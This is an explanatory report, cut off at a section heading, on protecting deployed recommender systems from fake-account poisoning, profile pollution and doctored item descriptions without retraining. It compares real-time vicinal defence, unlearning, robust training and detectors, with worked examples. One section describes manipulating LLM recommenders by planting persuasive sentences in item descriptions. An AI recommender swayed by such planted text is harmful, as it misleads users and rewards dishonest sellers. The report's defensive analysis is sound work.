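# Defending a deployed recommender system against manipulation without retraining it

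## How recommenders are manipulated and where a defence can act while they run

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few items a person is most likely to want, such as films, products, songs, news stories or posts. It works from records of what people have rated, bought, clicked or watched. Those records come mostly from the public, so anyone who wants to promote a product or harm a rival can try to falsify them. Most defences that researchers have proposed since the early 2000s act on the training data or the training procedure. A smaller group acts at inference time, when the trained model produces recommendations. These defences do not change the structure or training of the base model, which is the trained recommender as deployed, before any defence acts on it.

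### From past interactions to a top-K list

The running example is matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) described the method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, after their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. The ratings form a table with one row for each user, one column for each item, and almost every cell empty. The model assigns every user and item an embedding, a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, and estimates a missing rating by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

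For example, if a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (4, 1), the film's score for that user is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. A second film, with the embedding (1, 5), scores 1.4 for the same user. The system scores every item the user has not yet interacted with and shows the K items with the highest scores.

The training algorithm learns the embeddings by going through the known ratings one at a time, comparing each with the current prediction, and shifting the user's and item's embeddings slightly to reduce the error. A penalty on large embedding values keeps the model from just memorising the ratings. Fuller versions add an offset for each user and each item. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 lower than other people do, so the first estimate of Joe's rating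 for *Titanic* is 3.9.

Other models don't use this multiplication. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a user's row of ratings into a short code, then expands it again with the blanks filled in. A sequential recommender takes a user's interactions in chronological order and predicts the next item. An LLM recommender prompts a large language model with the user's history and the texts of the items, and the model produces the recommendation.

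### Fake users in the training data

Poisoning means planting false data in the data a model learns from. When the false data come from fake accounts that rate or click, the attack is usually called shilling, after *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), which set out much of the vocabulary. The attacker wants either to "push" a target item, so that more people see it, or to "nuke" it, so that fewer do.

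The training rule explains why this works. Suppose a fake account with the same embedding as the real user gives five stars to the film with the score of 1.4. The prediction is off by 3.6. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, a single training step moves the film's embedding from (1, 5) to about (1.32, 5.04). This raises the real user's predicted rating from 1.4 to 1.7, even though that user has done nothing. If the model has item offsets, the fake rating also raises the film's offset, which increases its score for everybody. Honest ratings of the film counteract these changes, but an obscure film has few of them, so Lam and Riedl expected unpopular items to be the easiest to manipulate.

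The fake account pulls the film towards real users only if its own embedding lies near theirs. To move it there, the attacker has the account rate other items too, called filler items. Much of the difference between attacks is in how the attacker chooses and rates these items.

In the random attack, filler ratings follow the general distribution of ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl drew them from a bell curve with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, so the attacker needed to know little more than those two numbers. They had each fake user rate every film, because the algorithms under attack give less weight to similarity based on few shared items, and they varied the number of fake users between 25 and 100. The average attack normally gives each filler item a rating near that item's own mean, which takes more knowledge and produces a more plausible profile. However, *Toward Robust Recommendation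 via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2024) describes an average attack with completely random filler ratings, so results reported for an "average attack" may not refer to the same method.

Optimised attacks compute the fake data instead of following a fixed recipe. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two nested problems. The attacker trains a model on the real and fake data together, then alters the fake data so that the trained model favours the target more, and repeats both steps. An attacker who cannot see the real model trains a substitute. Generated-profile attacks are designed to make fake profiles look genuine. One such attack, AUSH, uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces profiles and another is trained to tell them from real ones. A simpler generator blends two users'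 ratings into a plausible third profile.

Attackers in published experiments usually control between 1 and 5 per cent of accounts. Xu and colleagues use about 3 per cent and give each fake user no more ratings than the average real user has, reasoning that an unusually active account would trigger an alarm. On ML-1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, that means roughly 180 fake accounts with up to about 166 ratings each. They also assume that the attacker knows all the data, the model's structure and its parameters. Most real attackers know less, but the assumption is sensible for testing a defence.

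Large networks of fake accounts have been documented on deployed platforms. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the European Commission (2024) announced an investigation of TikTok on 17 December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The investigation's listed subjects included TikTok's recommender systems and the risk of their "coordinated inauthentic manipulation". TikTok (2024) reported blocking nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December. It also described a network of 4,453 fake accounts, to which it later added 22,764 more, that promoted a political party and, to a smaller extent, the candidate Călin Georgescu. The accounts mostly posted comments and had about three followers each. Somebody had paid a commercial vendor of fake engagement for the operation,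 but TikTok did not learn who. The figures are TikTok's own, and they count accounts and likes, so they do not measure how much anyone's recommendations changed. The investigation was still running almost two years after it opened, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*.

In a United States criminal case, Michael Smith pleaded guilty after setting thousands of fake accounts to stream AI-made songs (The Washington Times, 2026). Prosecutors said he spread the streams over hundreds of thousands of tracks because platforms would notice abnormal traffic on a single song. Smith wanted royalties rather than recommendations, but an attacker on a recommender has the same reason to make each account look ordinary.

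### Pollution of a real user's history

In profile pollution, the attacker inserts or replaces a few items in a real user's history. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *Potent but Stealthy* that poisoning requires many fake profiles or access to many accounts, whereas pollution changes a small part of individual histories and is harder to notice.

How soon a manipulated history affects recommendations depends on the model. A sequential or LLM recommender reads the user's history at each request, so two planted clicks on a gambling app can change the next list. A matrix factorisation model uses an embedding already computed from that history, so the clicks have no effect until the system recomputes the embedding.

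The same planted clicks can also do damage later. In the formal version of the attack that Su and colleagues study, the model is trained on the polluted histories and learns a false association between ordinary behaviour and the target item. The item is then shown more often to users whose histories nobody touched. Filtering one user's history just before serving recommendations does not remove an association the model has already learned.

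### Doctored item text and images

The remaining route for manipulation is the item's description, which sellers and publishers write themselves and an LLM recommender reads. *GuardAgent* (2026), which proposes a detector for manipulated descriptions, argues that fake ratings work less well against LLM recommenders, or apply only in part, so attackers change the wording instead. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes a small change, adding sentences such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to a description. The attack uses a familiar human bias to raise or lower the item's exposure.

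An attacker can rewrite an item's description with little effort and without access to the model's inner workings, and *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that a text crafted against one LLM recommender often works against others. Attackers can also alter pictures where the model takes them as input; Wang and colleagues mention altered phrases and visuals in news items. A plain matrix factorisation model does not take descriptions as input, so a rewritten description cannot affect it directly, but the model still learns from the clicks of people whom the description has fooled.

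### Measuring whether an attack worked

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack, because an attack on one film out of thousands hardly changes the average error. Lam and Riedl hypothesise that operators could be under successful attack without seeing it in their usual measures. Experiments therefore use the target hit ratio, which is the share of users with no previous interaction with the target item who find it in their top K recommendations.

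Suppose a service has 1,050 users and 50 have already rated the target item, leaving 1,000 eligible users. If the item is in the top K for 600 of them, the target hit ratio is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. With several target items, the reported figure is the mean of their ratios. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, each attack promoted five unpopular items whose ratio had been 0. On ML-1M, with K at 50, one optimised attack on a matrix factorisation model raised the ratio to 0.998.

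The choice of K and the baseline can both mislead here. Xu and colleagues set K to 50 for three sets of film ratings and to 500 for a set of 25,602 items from the review site Yelp, but 500 suggestions are far more than a visitor would scroll through. Twenty years earlier, Lam and Riedl had asked whether the rank of the 500th item matters to someone who looks at ten. The baseline matters because a fairly popular item might reach 0.3 on its merits, and a defence that drove it to 0 would harm it as a rival's attack would. Xu and colleagues say the proper goal is to return the item to the popularity it had before the attack.

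### One request, and four places to intervene

A working recommender has several steps besides multiplying embeddings. One example is the "For You" feed of the social network X, which released the feed's code in January 2026. When someone opens the feed, the system first fetches their engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, about 1,500 according to *Decoding the X For You Algorithm* (martinuke0, 2026), attaches author and media details to each, and drops duplicates and posts from blocked accounts. According to X (2026), a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then ranks the remaining posts. The best-ranked posts make up the feed. This order of history, candidates, scoring and final list is common, though a shop with a small catalogue may skip gathering candidates and score everything.

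A defence can act between these stages. It can delete or replace suspicious entries in the history before the model reads them, which is called history purification. It can screen the candidates' texts and images once they are attached. Just before scoring, it can adjust the model's parameters for the person about to be served. Xu and colleagues' Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD) does this by briefly training the model on similar users. If the score combines the opinions of identifiable other people, the defence can limit each person's influence on it.

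| Point of intervention | Manipulation within reach | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's history | Profile pollution | A model that reads the history at each request |
| The item's content | Doctored text or images | A model that uses that content |
| The model's parameters | Fake users already in the training data | Write access to the parameters, and trustworthy data to adapt them with |
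| The weight of each rater | Fake users | A score computed from individual ratings at serving time |

The older neighbourhood methods can meet the requirement in the last row, but matrix factorisation cannot. Koren and colleagues illustrate neighbourhood methods with a viewer called Joe. The system finds people who liked the same films as Joe and recommends what else they liked. Their ratings are still separate when Joe's request arrives, so an operator can cap each person's influence. In matrix factorisation, training has already combined all the ratings of a film into its embedding, so an operator cannot cap individual raters at serving time. Koren and colleagues suggest giving less weight to doubtful ratings, such as those from adversarial users, but the weights are part of the training objective, so applying them requires retraining.

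### What "without retraining" allows

An inference-time defence can make any change that leaves the base model intact once the request is over. It can filter the input, add a wrapper (code around the model that checks its inputs or outputs), or temporarily change the parameters. Temporary parameter changes are the borderline case, because RVD runs training steps on a handful of users for every request. RVD still counts as an inference-time defence because it restores the stored parameters before serving the next person and doesn't require changes to the original training run.

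This report excludes defences that permanently change or replace the model. These include cleaning the data set and training afresh, training with a loss function that ignores outliers, training against simulated attacks, and lasting unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular data. Such methods make up most of the literature. Wang and colleagues sorted the 46 defence papers they reviewed into two categories, filtering the data before training and making the training robust, and a defence that acts during serving fits neither.

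If a model trained on poisoned data is not retrained, the planted ratings still influence its embeddings. The operator therefore has to apply the defence at every request, and any request that bypasses it gets the manipulated list.

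## Deciding between a defence at inference, cleaning the data, robust training and unlearning

An operator who suspects fake accounts can use a defence at inference, delete the accounts before the next training run, train in a way that gives false ratings less influence, or use unlearning on the trained model. The choice depends on four facts, which are best established in order.

The operator first needs to know whether the false data has already affected the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Fake accounts that registered after the last training run have not yet affected a matrix factorisation model, so deleting them before the next run solves the problem. But a polluted history or a doctored description can do damage as soon as a model reads it, so the operator has to deal with it at inference, whatever happens to the training data.

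If the model has already been trained on the false data, the operator next needs to know whether anyone can identify the fake accounts. Deletion and unlearning both require a list of them, while robust training and inference-time defences can work without one. The operator then needs the date of the next retraining, which determines how long a stopgap has to last, and finally needs to know who can change the training pipeline. A shop that rents its recommender from a vendor may control only the model's inputs and outputs.

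### Deleting fake accounts before training

The filters that Wang and colleagues reviewed learn from labelled examples of fake accounts, group accounts by behaviour without labels, or estimate how far each record can be trusted. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example that learns from labels, and it detects fake accounts in two stages. First, a lightweight behavioural check flags users whose interactions are too similar to another user's or include an unusually large share of unpopular items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of everything a flagged user interacted with to assess whether a real person would have such a history. Li and colleagues fine-tuned this small model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for misclassifying a genuine user.

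The tests of SemanticShield used film ratings (ML-1M), news clicks and clothing purchases, with fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones. On average across six kinds of attack, it caught 100, 99.4 and 99.7 per cent of the fakes on the three data sets, respectively. It wrongly flagged 0.07, 0.24 and 0.51 per cent of genuine users. An older detector, PCA-VarSelect, missed every fake in four of the six attacks on ML-1M and still flagged about 17 per cent of the genuine users.

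Even a false alarm rate of half a per cent matters when fakes are rare. The clothing data would have 100 fakes for every 10,000 genuine users. SemanticShield would flag nearly all the fakes and 51 genuine users, so about one in three deleted accounts would belong to a genuine user.

The detection rates also come from favourable conditions. The detector was fine-tuned on fakes made by the same six attack methods. It still caught between 96.7 and 100 per cent of fakes from two methods left out of the fine-tuning, but both were existing attacks that were not designed to evade SemanticShield. Li and colleagues also report only general accuracy after cleaning. On ML-1M, the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top 50 fell from 34.65 to 34.34 per cent under attack and recovered to 34.50 after cleaning. They do not report the exposure of the promoted items, which the attacker wanted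 to increase.

To use a detector like this, the operator needs item texts, labelled fakes (real or simulated) and access to the data before training. Deleting the fakes does not change the current model, so its recommendations stay manipulated until a newly trained model replaces it.

### Training that gives false ratings less influence

Robust training is for operators who expect some fakes to get past detection. Xu and colleagues compared RVD with three robust training methods.

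He, He and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial personalised ranking (APR) in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. At each training step, APR computes the small shift in the embeddings that would most damage the ranking, then trains the model to rank well despite that shift. He and colleagues designed APR to improve accuracy on unseen data, not to resist fake users. They had found that on one data set a worst-case shift cut a standard measure of ranking quality by 21.2 per cent, while a random shift of the same size cut it by 1.6 per cent.

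The other two methods deal with suspicious ratings more directly. *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization* (Cheng and Hurley, 2010) presents least trimmed squares matrix factorisation (LTSMF), which fits the embeddings to the ratings with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest. Robust matrix factorisation (RMF) keeps every rating but limits how much a badly fitting one can affect the embeddings.

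Both rely on false ratings standing out. A single five-star rating for a film with a predicted score of 1.4 is 3.6 stars off, so LTSMF would probably drop it. But if 180 fake accounts rate an obscure film that has three honest ratings, the model may learn to fit the fakes, and the honest ratings become the outliers. Genuine ratings from users with unusual tastes also produce large errors, so trimming can discard them too.

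An attacker who adapts may still defeat all three methods. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *PORE* to give a mathematical guarantee against such attackers. PORE draws many random subsets of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and recommends the items that get the most votes from these recommenders. A small random subset has a fair chance of containing no fake users, in which case the attack doesn't affect the recommender trained on it. For a given number of fake users, Jia and colleagues can then prove that at least r of a user's N recommendations will stay the same, whatever ratings the fake users give.

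Voting does not reduce accuracy much on ordinary data. With one type of base recommender on ML-1M, the share of the top ten recommendations that users liked fell from 0.270 to 0.263; with another, it rose from 0.324 to 0.363. The default set-up uses 100,000 recommenders, each trained on data from 500 of the 6,040 users.

The guarantee weakens quickly as fake users are added. One fake user ends up in about 8 per cent of the subsets. With 60 fake users, about 1 per cent of all users, fewer than one subset in a hundred has no fake users, and Jia and colleagues' formula then guarantees none of the ten recommendations. Smaller subsets tolerate more fake users but make each recommender less accurate.

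A more basic problem for anyone worried about promotion is that the guarantee covers attacks that try to spoil recommendations in general. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations are certain to stay the same, the attacker's item can still take the tenth place, and this can happen for every user. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to limit a promoted item's exposure.

PORE's protection comes from training each voter on a different subset of users, so it is not an inference-time defence, even though the votes can be counted when a request arrives. The base model, trained on all users, is not part of the vote, so an operator who adopts PORE replaces it.

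### Unlearning accounts already known to be fake

An operator who has identified the fake data can consider unlearning, which aims to match the result of retraining without that data while using a fraction of the computation. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test, in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*.

They worked with TIGER, a generative recommender that gives each item a short code of tokens and recommends an item by generating its code one token at a time. Similar items often share tokens, so unlearning a promoted item can also lower the scores of items like it. Suppose the three tokens of a promoted shampoo have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to a score of 0.04. A second shampoo shares the first two tokens and has 0.3 for the third, so its score is 0.03. If unlearning halves the probability of the first token, it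 halves both scores, although nobody promoted the second shampoo.

The experiment used Amazon data on beauty products, sports goods and toys. Lubitzsch and colleagues added one fake user for every 100 real ones and ran a bandwagon attack, in which each fake history contains the target item once and popular items everywhere else. They trained one model with the fake users and a reference model without them. They then gave the unlearning method all the fake users' interactions to forget.

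The method updates the poisoned model with four aims at once:

- It keeps training on real interactions, to repair the damage that forgetting does to accuracy.
- On the fake interactions it runs training in reverse, which makes the target less likely to follow a fake user's history.
- For real users' histories, it pushes the target below the item that the user in fact chose next.
- It supports the combined probability of the eight items most similar to the target. (The "neighbourhood" in the method's name is this group of items, not a group of similar users.)

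The main measure is the share of test histories for which the target appears in the top ten. Lubitzsch and colleagues report how far this share is from the reference model's share, so recommending the target too rarely counts as an error, just as leftover promotion does. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, averaged over 15 runs per data set. The column for a banned item shows the gap if the target were never recommended, which equals the reference model's share. Accuracy is ranking quality relative to the reference model.

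| Data set | Fake users | Gap after the attack | Gap after unlearning | Gap with the item banned | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 226 | 0.902 | 0.081 | 0.072 | 96.2% |
| Sports | 360 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 101.8% |
| Toys | 197 | 0.221 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 96.8% |

Unlearning took 3.9 seconds on the beauty data, while retraining took 15,586 seconds (more than four hours). The poisoned models already had between 95 and 100 per cent of the reference accuracy, so unlearning changed general accuracy very little.

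The fourth aim seems to work. In one set of runs on the beauty data, reverse training plus repair kept 97 per cent of the reference model's accuracy overall, but only 87 per cent on test cases whose correct answer shared the target's first token. The full method reached 108 per cent on those cases. This figure is rough because the reference model had the correct answer in its top ten in only about 30 of the 523 cases, but the advantage over plain repair was larger than chance would explain.

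On exposure, unlearning came about as close to the reference model as banning the item would have, and on the beauty data a ban would have come slightly closer. This matters mainly when the target is popular. In another test on the beauty data, with codes built differently, the reference model showed popular targets for 0.436 per cent of histories and the unlearned model showed them for none. Simple fine-tuning came closer to the reference. An attacker could exploit this by promoting a rival's popular product with obvious fakes, so that the operator's unlearning suppresses it.

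The attack was also mild, changing exposure on the sports data by less than 0.2 percentage points, so there was little to undo. Xu and colleagues' strongest attack on matrix factorisation, which used more fakes and longer lists, put its targets in front of nearly every eligible user. Nobody has shown that unlearning can reverse an attack of that size.

The greatest limitation in practice is that unlearning needs a list of the fake users. Lubitzsch and colleagues knew every fake user because they had planted them. An operator would have to rely on a detector, which misses some fakes and flags some real customers. The experiment does not cover incomplete or mistaken lists, or repeated rounds of unlearning.

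Results from other models are further reason for caution about unlearning. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) compared seven unlearning methods on nine recommender models. Some methods matched retraining in some settings, but results varied widely between data sets and models. In tests on image classifiers, *MUBox* (2025) found that success at removing poison depended heavily on the type of attack, even though the tests assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning when all the data to be forgotten was poisoned.

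### How long an inference-time defence has to run

Without a usable list of fakes, the operator can only choose robust training, an inference-time defence, or both. The operator can apply the inference-time defence to the current model, but that model remains poisoned.

Retraining does not always remove the need for a defence at inference. If a service retrains every night on its full record of interactions, and the fake ratings are still in that record, each new model learns from them again. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, make the same point about machine learning in general: retraining is the gold standard when the owner knows all the data to be removed, but if some of the poison remains unidentified, retraining reproduces its effect in the new model.

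Cleaning the data with a detector can leave many fakes behind. In the SemanticShield experiments, an older detector called CBS caught 95 per cent of the fakes on ML-1M, but only 27 per cent of those made by one optimised attack on the clothing data. An operator who relied on CBS in the second case would train the next model on almost three quarters of the fakes. The inference-time defence has to stay on until a model trained without the false data goes live. A service that trains only on recent interactions, such as those from the last 90 days, will eventually stop training on the false ratings, provided the attacker stops adding new ones.

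Unlearning has the same weakness if the operator edits the model but leaves the fake accounts in the training data. The next training run will restore their influence, so the operator has to remove them from both. If the service retrains nightly, unlearning saves at most a day compared with deleting the accounts and waiting for the next run. It is much more useful to a service that retrains every few months.

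Unlearning and RVD both need write access to the model's parameters and some real interactions to train on, so access to the model matters little when choosing between them. Someone who can run RVD and has a reliable list of fakes should therefore consider unlearning first, because it adds no computation to later requests. Someone who can't change the parameters can still clean histories or screen item texts, but neither removes what the model has already learned from fake accounts.

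| Situation | Response | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not yet trained on the fake accounts | Delete them before the next run | A detector with few false alarms |
| In the weights, accounts known, retraining soon | Delete them and retrain | Access to the training data |
| In the weights, accounts known, retraining distant or costly | Unlearn, and delete them from the training data too | Write access to the parameters; a check that the item has its normal exposure back |
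| In the weights, accounts unknown, training open to change | Robust training at the next run, with an inference-time defence until then | False ratings that stand out from honest ones |
| In the weights, accounts unknown, training out of reach | An inference-time defence at every request | Write access to the parameters, or a score computed from individual ratings |
| False data in a user's history or an item's description | Clean or screen it before the model reads it | Control over the model's input |

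## Fine-tuning the model on similar users before each recommendation

For a model that has already learned from unidentified fake accounts, one option is Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD), the brief training on similar users that Xu and colleagues proposed in a 2023 preprint. ("Vicinal" means neighbouring.)

Long before this procedure was used in security, statisticians in the 1970s began to fit a separate model around each point they wanted to predict, a technique known as locally weighted regression. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) explains that this helps because each model only has to be right for one input, rather than for every possible input as a fixed model does. Even a straight-line model can follow a strongly curved pattern if it is refitted at each point.

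Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, did the same with language models. For each test text, they retrieved the most similar texts from a database of about 200 million, trained the model briefly on each, made the prediction and reset the parameters. Training on fifty neighbours reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 20 per cent, and the nearest 20 gave most of that gain. *Real-Time Learning from An Expert in Deep Recommendation Systems with Marginal Distance* (2021) describes a recommender that prepares for a new user by fine-tuning on the k existing users with the closest profiles. All this work aimed at accuracy, whereas Xu, Wu and Lian applied the procedure to a model that has learned from partly false data.

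### The steps for a single request

The operator trains the base model as usual, on all accounts including any fakes, and stores a copy of its parameters. RVD then does the following each time a user asks for recommendations:

1. It measures the distance between the user's embedding and the embedding of every account. This is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each coordinate, add the squares and take the square root.
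2. It sorts the distances and keeps the k closest accounts, the neighbours.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the neighbours' data alone.
4. It scores the items for the user with the fine-tuned model and shows the top K.
5. It copies the stored parameters back before serving the next user.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm loops over accounts, including that of the user being served, whose distance from their own embedding is 0. If the algorithm is read literally, one of the k neighbours is therefore always the user.

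The fine-tuning follows the base model's training procedure, and k is the only new setting. Xu, Wu and Lian do not report the number of training steps, which determines how much the model changes. Hardt and Sun report that they took one step per neighbour, starting with the nearest, and that the reverse order worked significantly worse.

RVD also needs user embeddings to measure the distances between users. Matrix factorisation produces them, but some autoencoders don't. *AutoRec* (Sedhain, Menon and colleagues, 2015) describes one autoencoder that reads a user's row of ratings and another that reads an item's column. The item version was more accurate on ML-1M, with a typical error of 0.83 stars against 0.87, but it has no user embeddings, so an operator who runs it would have to find neighbours another way.

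### Why the neighbours might be trustworthy

Xu and colleagues motivate RVD with a two-dimensional plot of all user embeddings from an autoencoder they attacked with two kinds of optimised fake users. The fake users lay among the real ones, with no separate cluster for a filter to remove. The researchers suggest that because each user rates few items, the model learns little about large parts of the embedding space, which attackers can exploit. Making the model reliable everywhere would take a more expressive model and an impractical amount of extra data, so RVD aims to make it reliable only around one user, for one request.

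This defence does not require anyone to identify the fake users, but honest users must outnumber them among the neighbours. Xu, Wu and Lian argue that fakes are already rare in the whole data set and will be even rarer in a neighbourhood. The plot does not support the claim that they will be rarer in a neighbourhood. If 180 fakes are spread evenly among the 6,040 real users of ML-1M, they make up about 3 per cent of an average neighbourhood, the same share as in the whole data set. With 12 neighbours each, about 30 per cent of users would have at least one fake neighbour.

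Fakes would be rarer near real users if they occupied a separate region. Xu, Wu and Lian give this explanation in an appendix for strong results on ML-100K, a smaller set of film ratings. But such fakes would also be fairly easy to filter out, so there would be much less reason to use RVD. Under either explanation, a large majority of most users' neighbours would still be honest, unless an attacker deliberately placed fakes near them.

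### A worked example

For example, a matrix factorisation model might use two numbers per embedding and treat every unrated item as a rating of 0 during training. The user's embedding is (1, 0.5), and fake accounts have moved a promoted item's embedding to (2, 2), so the item's score for this user is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

With k = 3, the neighbours are at (1, 0.4), (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.6), which are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14 away from the user. A fake account at (0.6, 1.2) is 0.81 away, so RVD leaves it out. None of the neighbours has rated the promoted item, so the training target for each is 0, while the model predicts 2.8, 2.8 and 3.4.

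Training reduces half the sum of the squared errors. To find the direction of the step, multiply each neighbour's error by that neighbour's embedding and add the results:

2.8 × (1, 0.4) + 2.8 × (0.9, 0.5) + 3.4 × (1.1, 0.6) = (9.06, 4.56)

With a step size of 0.1, the item moves from (2, 2) to (1.094, 1.544), and its score for the user falls to 1.094 + 0.5 × 1.544 ≈ 1.87. If the neighbours' embeddings stay fixed, a second step lowers the score to 1.16 and a third to 0.72.

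By contrast, fine-tuning barely changes the score of a film at (3, 2) that all three neighbours rated 4. The model predicts 3.8, 3.7 and 4.5 for them, so the errors are small and largely cancel. One step moves the film's score for the user from 4 to about 3.99. The promoted item's score therefore drops from three quarters of the film's score to less than half of it.

### Honest items that no neighbour has rated

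The calculation uses only the item's embedding and the neighbours' ratings, so the result is the same whether fake users or a few honest enthusiasts moved the item to (2, 2). The table shows the same single step applied to several items.

| Item | Embedding | Neighbours' ratings | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted item | (2, 2) | None | 3.00 | 1.87 |
| Well-known film | (3, 2) | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
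| Honest niche film | (2.5, 1.5) | None | 3.25 | 2.02 |
| Niche film with one fan | (2, 2) | 5 from the second neighbour | 3.00 | 2.44 |

The legitimate niche film loses more than a third of its score, as does the promoted item. The score drops less if one of the neighbours is a fan, but a fake user who gave the same rating would reduce the drop by the same amount.

Many items have no rating from any neighbour. An average user of ML-1M has rated about 166 films, so 12 average users have rated fewer than 2,000 of the 3,706 films, even if no two have rated the same film. That leaves at least 46 per cent unrated. On the Yelp data, with 100 neighbours and about 38 ratings each, the share is at least 85 per cent. Most of those items would never have reached the user's list anyway, but some would have been good discoveries.

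With enough fine-tuning steps, each item's score approaches roughly the average of the neighbours' ratings, zeros included. RVD then behaves much like the older neighbourhood methods, which recommend what similar people liked. This explains why it can suppress a promoted item and why it may favour popular items over obscure ones. Autoencoders already have that tendency. *Noise Contrastive Estimation for Autoencoding-based One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a strong popularity bias in AutoRec and its variants.

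### How the loss treats missing ratings

All of this depends on counting an unrated item as 0, which many recommenders do not do. Koren and colleagues fit star ratings using only the errors on known ratings. For clicks and purchases, they fill in the whole table, because the absence of a click is also information.

If the loss covers only known ratings, it leaves out the promoted item, because none of the neighbours has rated it. The item's embedding stays at (2, 2) and its score for the user stays at 3. The item can still drop in the ranking if fine-tuning raises other items above it, or if the user is one of the neighbours and fine-tuning changes the user's own embedding. In an autoencoder, all items share the part of the network that compresses a user's row, so training on other items can also change the promoted item's score, though not necessarily downwards.

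Xu and colleagues do not state which loss the fine-tuning uses, but their paper mostly suggests one computed on known ratings only. When describing a rival method, they write the matrix factorisation loss as a sum over ratings greater than 0, and they note elsewhere that a 0 does not necessarily mean a low rating. Sedhain and colleagues also train the original AutoRec on known ratings only. However, RVD cut the target hit ratio of one attack on matrix factorisation from 0.998 to 0.002, which is hard to explain without some direct correction. Anyone who builds RVD from the paper has to choose a loss, and the choice may determine whether the defence works.

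A system that learns only from clicks or purchases often samples only some of the items a user hasn't touched and counts those as 0. RVD would then correct the promoted item only if it was in the sample. If each of 12 average ML-1M neighbours contributes one sampled zero for every film they have rated, the chance that at least one sample includes a given unrated film is about 44 per cent. A single pass would therefore miss the promoted item in more than half of requests.

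Experiments on other kinds of model are another reason to care about the loss. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a language model. One method was to continue training on only the clean data. This worked well on images against an attack that lowers overall accuracy. With 2.5 per cent of the images poisoned, it raised accuracy from about 70 to 87 per cent, compared with 89 for full retraining. But it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular outputs, which are more like attacks that promote an item.

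Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's parameters in directions that clean data barely affects. In a small linear regression experiment, the change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the change that clean data produced. A loss that skips unrated items is an extreme case, since the neighbours' data then has no effect on the promoted item's embedding. If unrated items count as 0, every neighbour who has ignored the item supplies a correction. The image and language experiments had no equivalent correction, so their failures may not carry over to the version of RVD that counts unrated items as 0.

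### The theorem behind RVD

Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Their Theorem 1 starts with a data set of n entries and deletes all but k of them, which here means keeping only the neighbours. It makes three assumptions about the loss:

- It is L-Lipschitz, so moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance.
- It is M-smooth, so the slope of the loss changes by at most M for each unit of distance.
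- It is m-strongly convex. The loss has the shape of a bowl that curves upwards by at least m everywhere, and so it has a single lowest point.

The operator first trains on all n entries for T steps of gradient descent, then on the k remaining entries for I steps, always with the step size 2/(M + m). Let γ = (M − m)/(M + m), which is a number between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest distance between any two allowed settings of the parameters. The first run must be long enough, with T at least I − log_γ(Dmn/2L). The theorem then limits how far the loss on the k entries is from its lowest possible value. As printed, the gap is at most of the order of

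L² γ^(2I) log²(n/k) / (m² M).

The proof starts from the fact that deleting one entry from a data set of n entries moves the lowest point of the loss by at most 2L/(mn). Deleting n − k entries one after another moves it by at most the sum of these shifts, about (2L/m) × log(n/k). The first run brought the parameters close to the lowest point for the full data, so fine-tuning starts at most roughly this far from the new lowest point. Each step of fine-tuning multiplies the remaining distance by at most γ. Because the loss is smooth, the final difference in loss is at most M/2 times the square of the final distance.

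That last conversion puts M in the numerator, where the printed formula should also have it. The corrected bound still shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. If M is ten times m, for example, γ is about 0.82 and ten steps reduce the bound to about 2 per cent of its starting value.

A second theorem covers losses that are convex but not strongly convex. A penalty on large parameter values supplies the curvature these losses lack, but it also introduces an extra term, mD², that does not shrink with more fine-tuning steps.

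### Convexity, and the honesty of the neighbours

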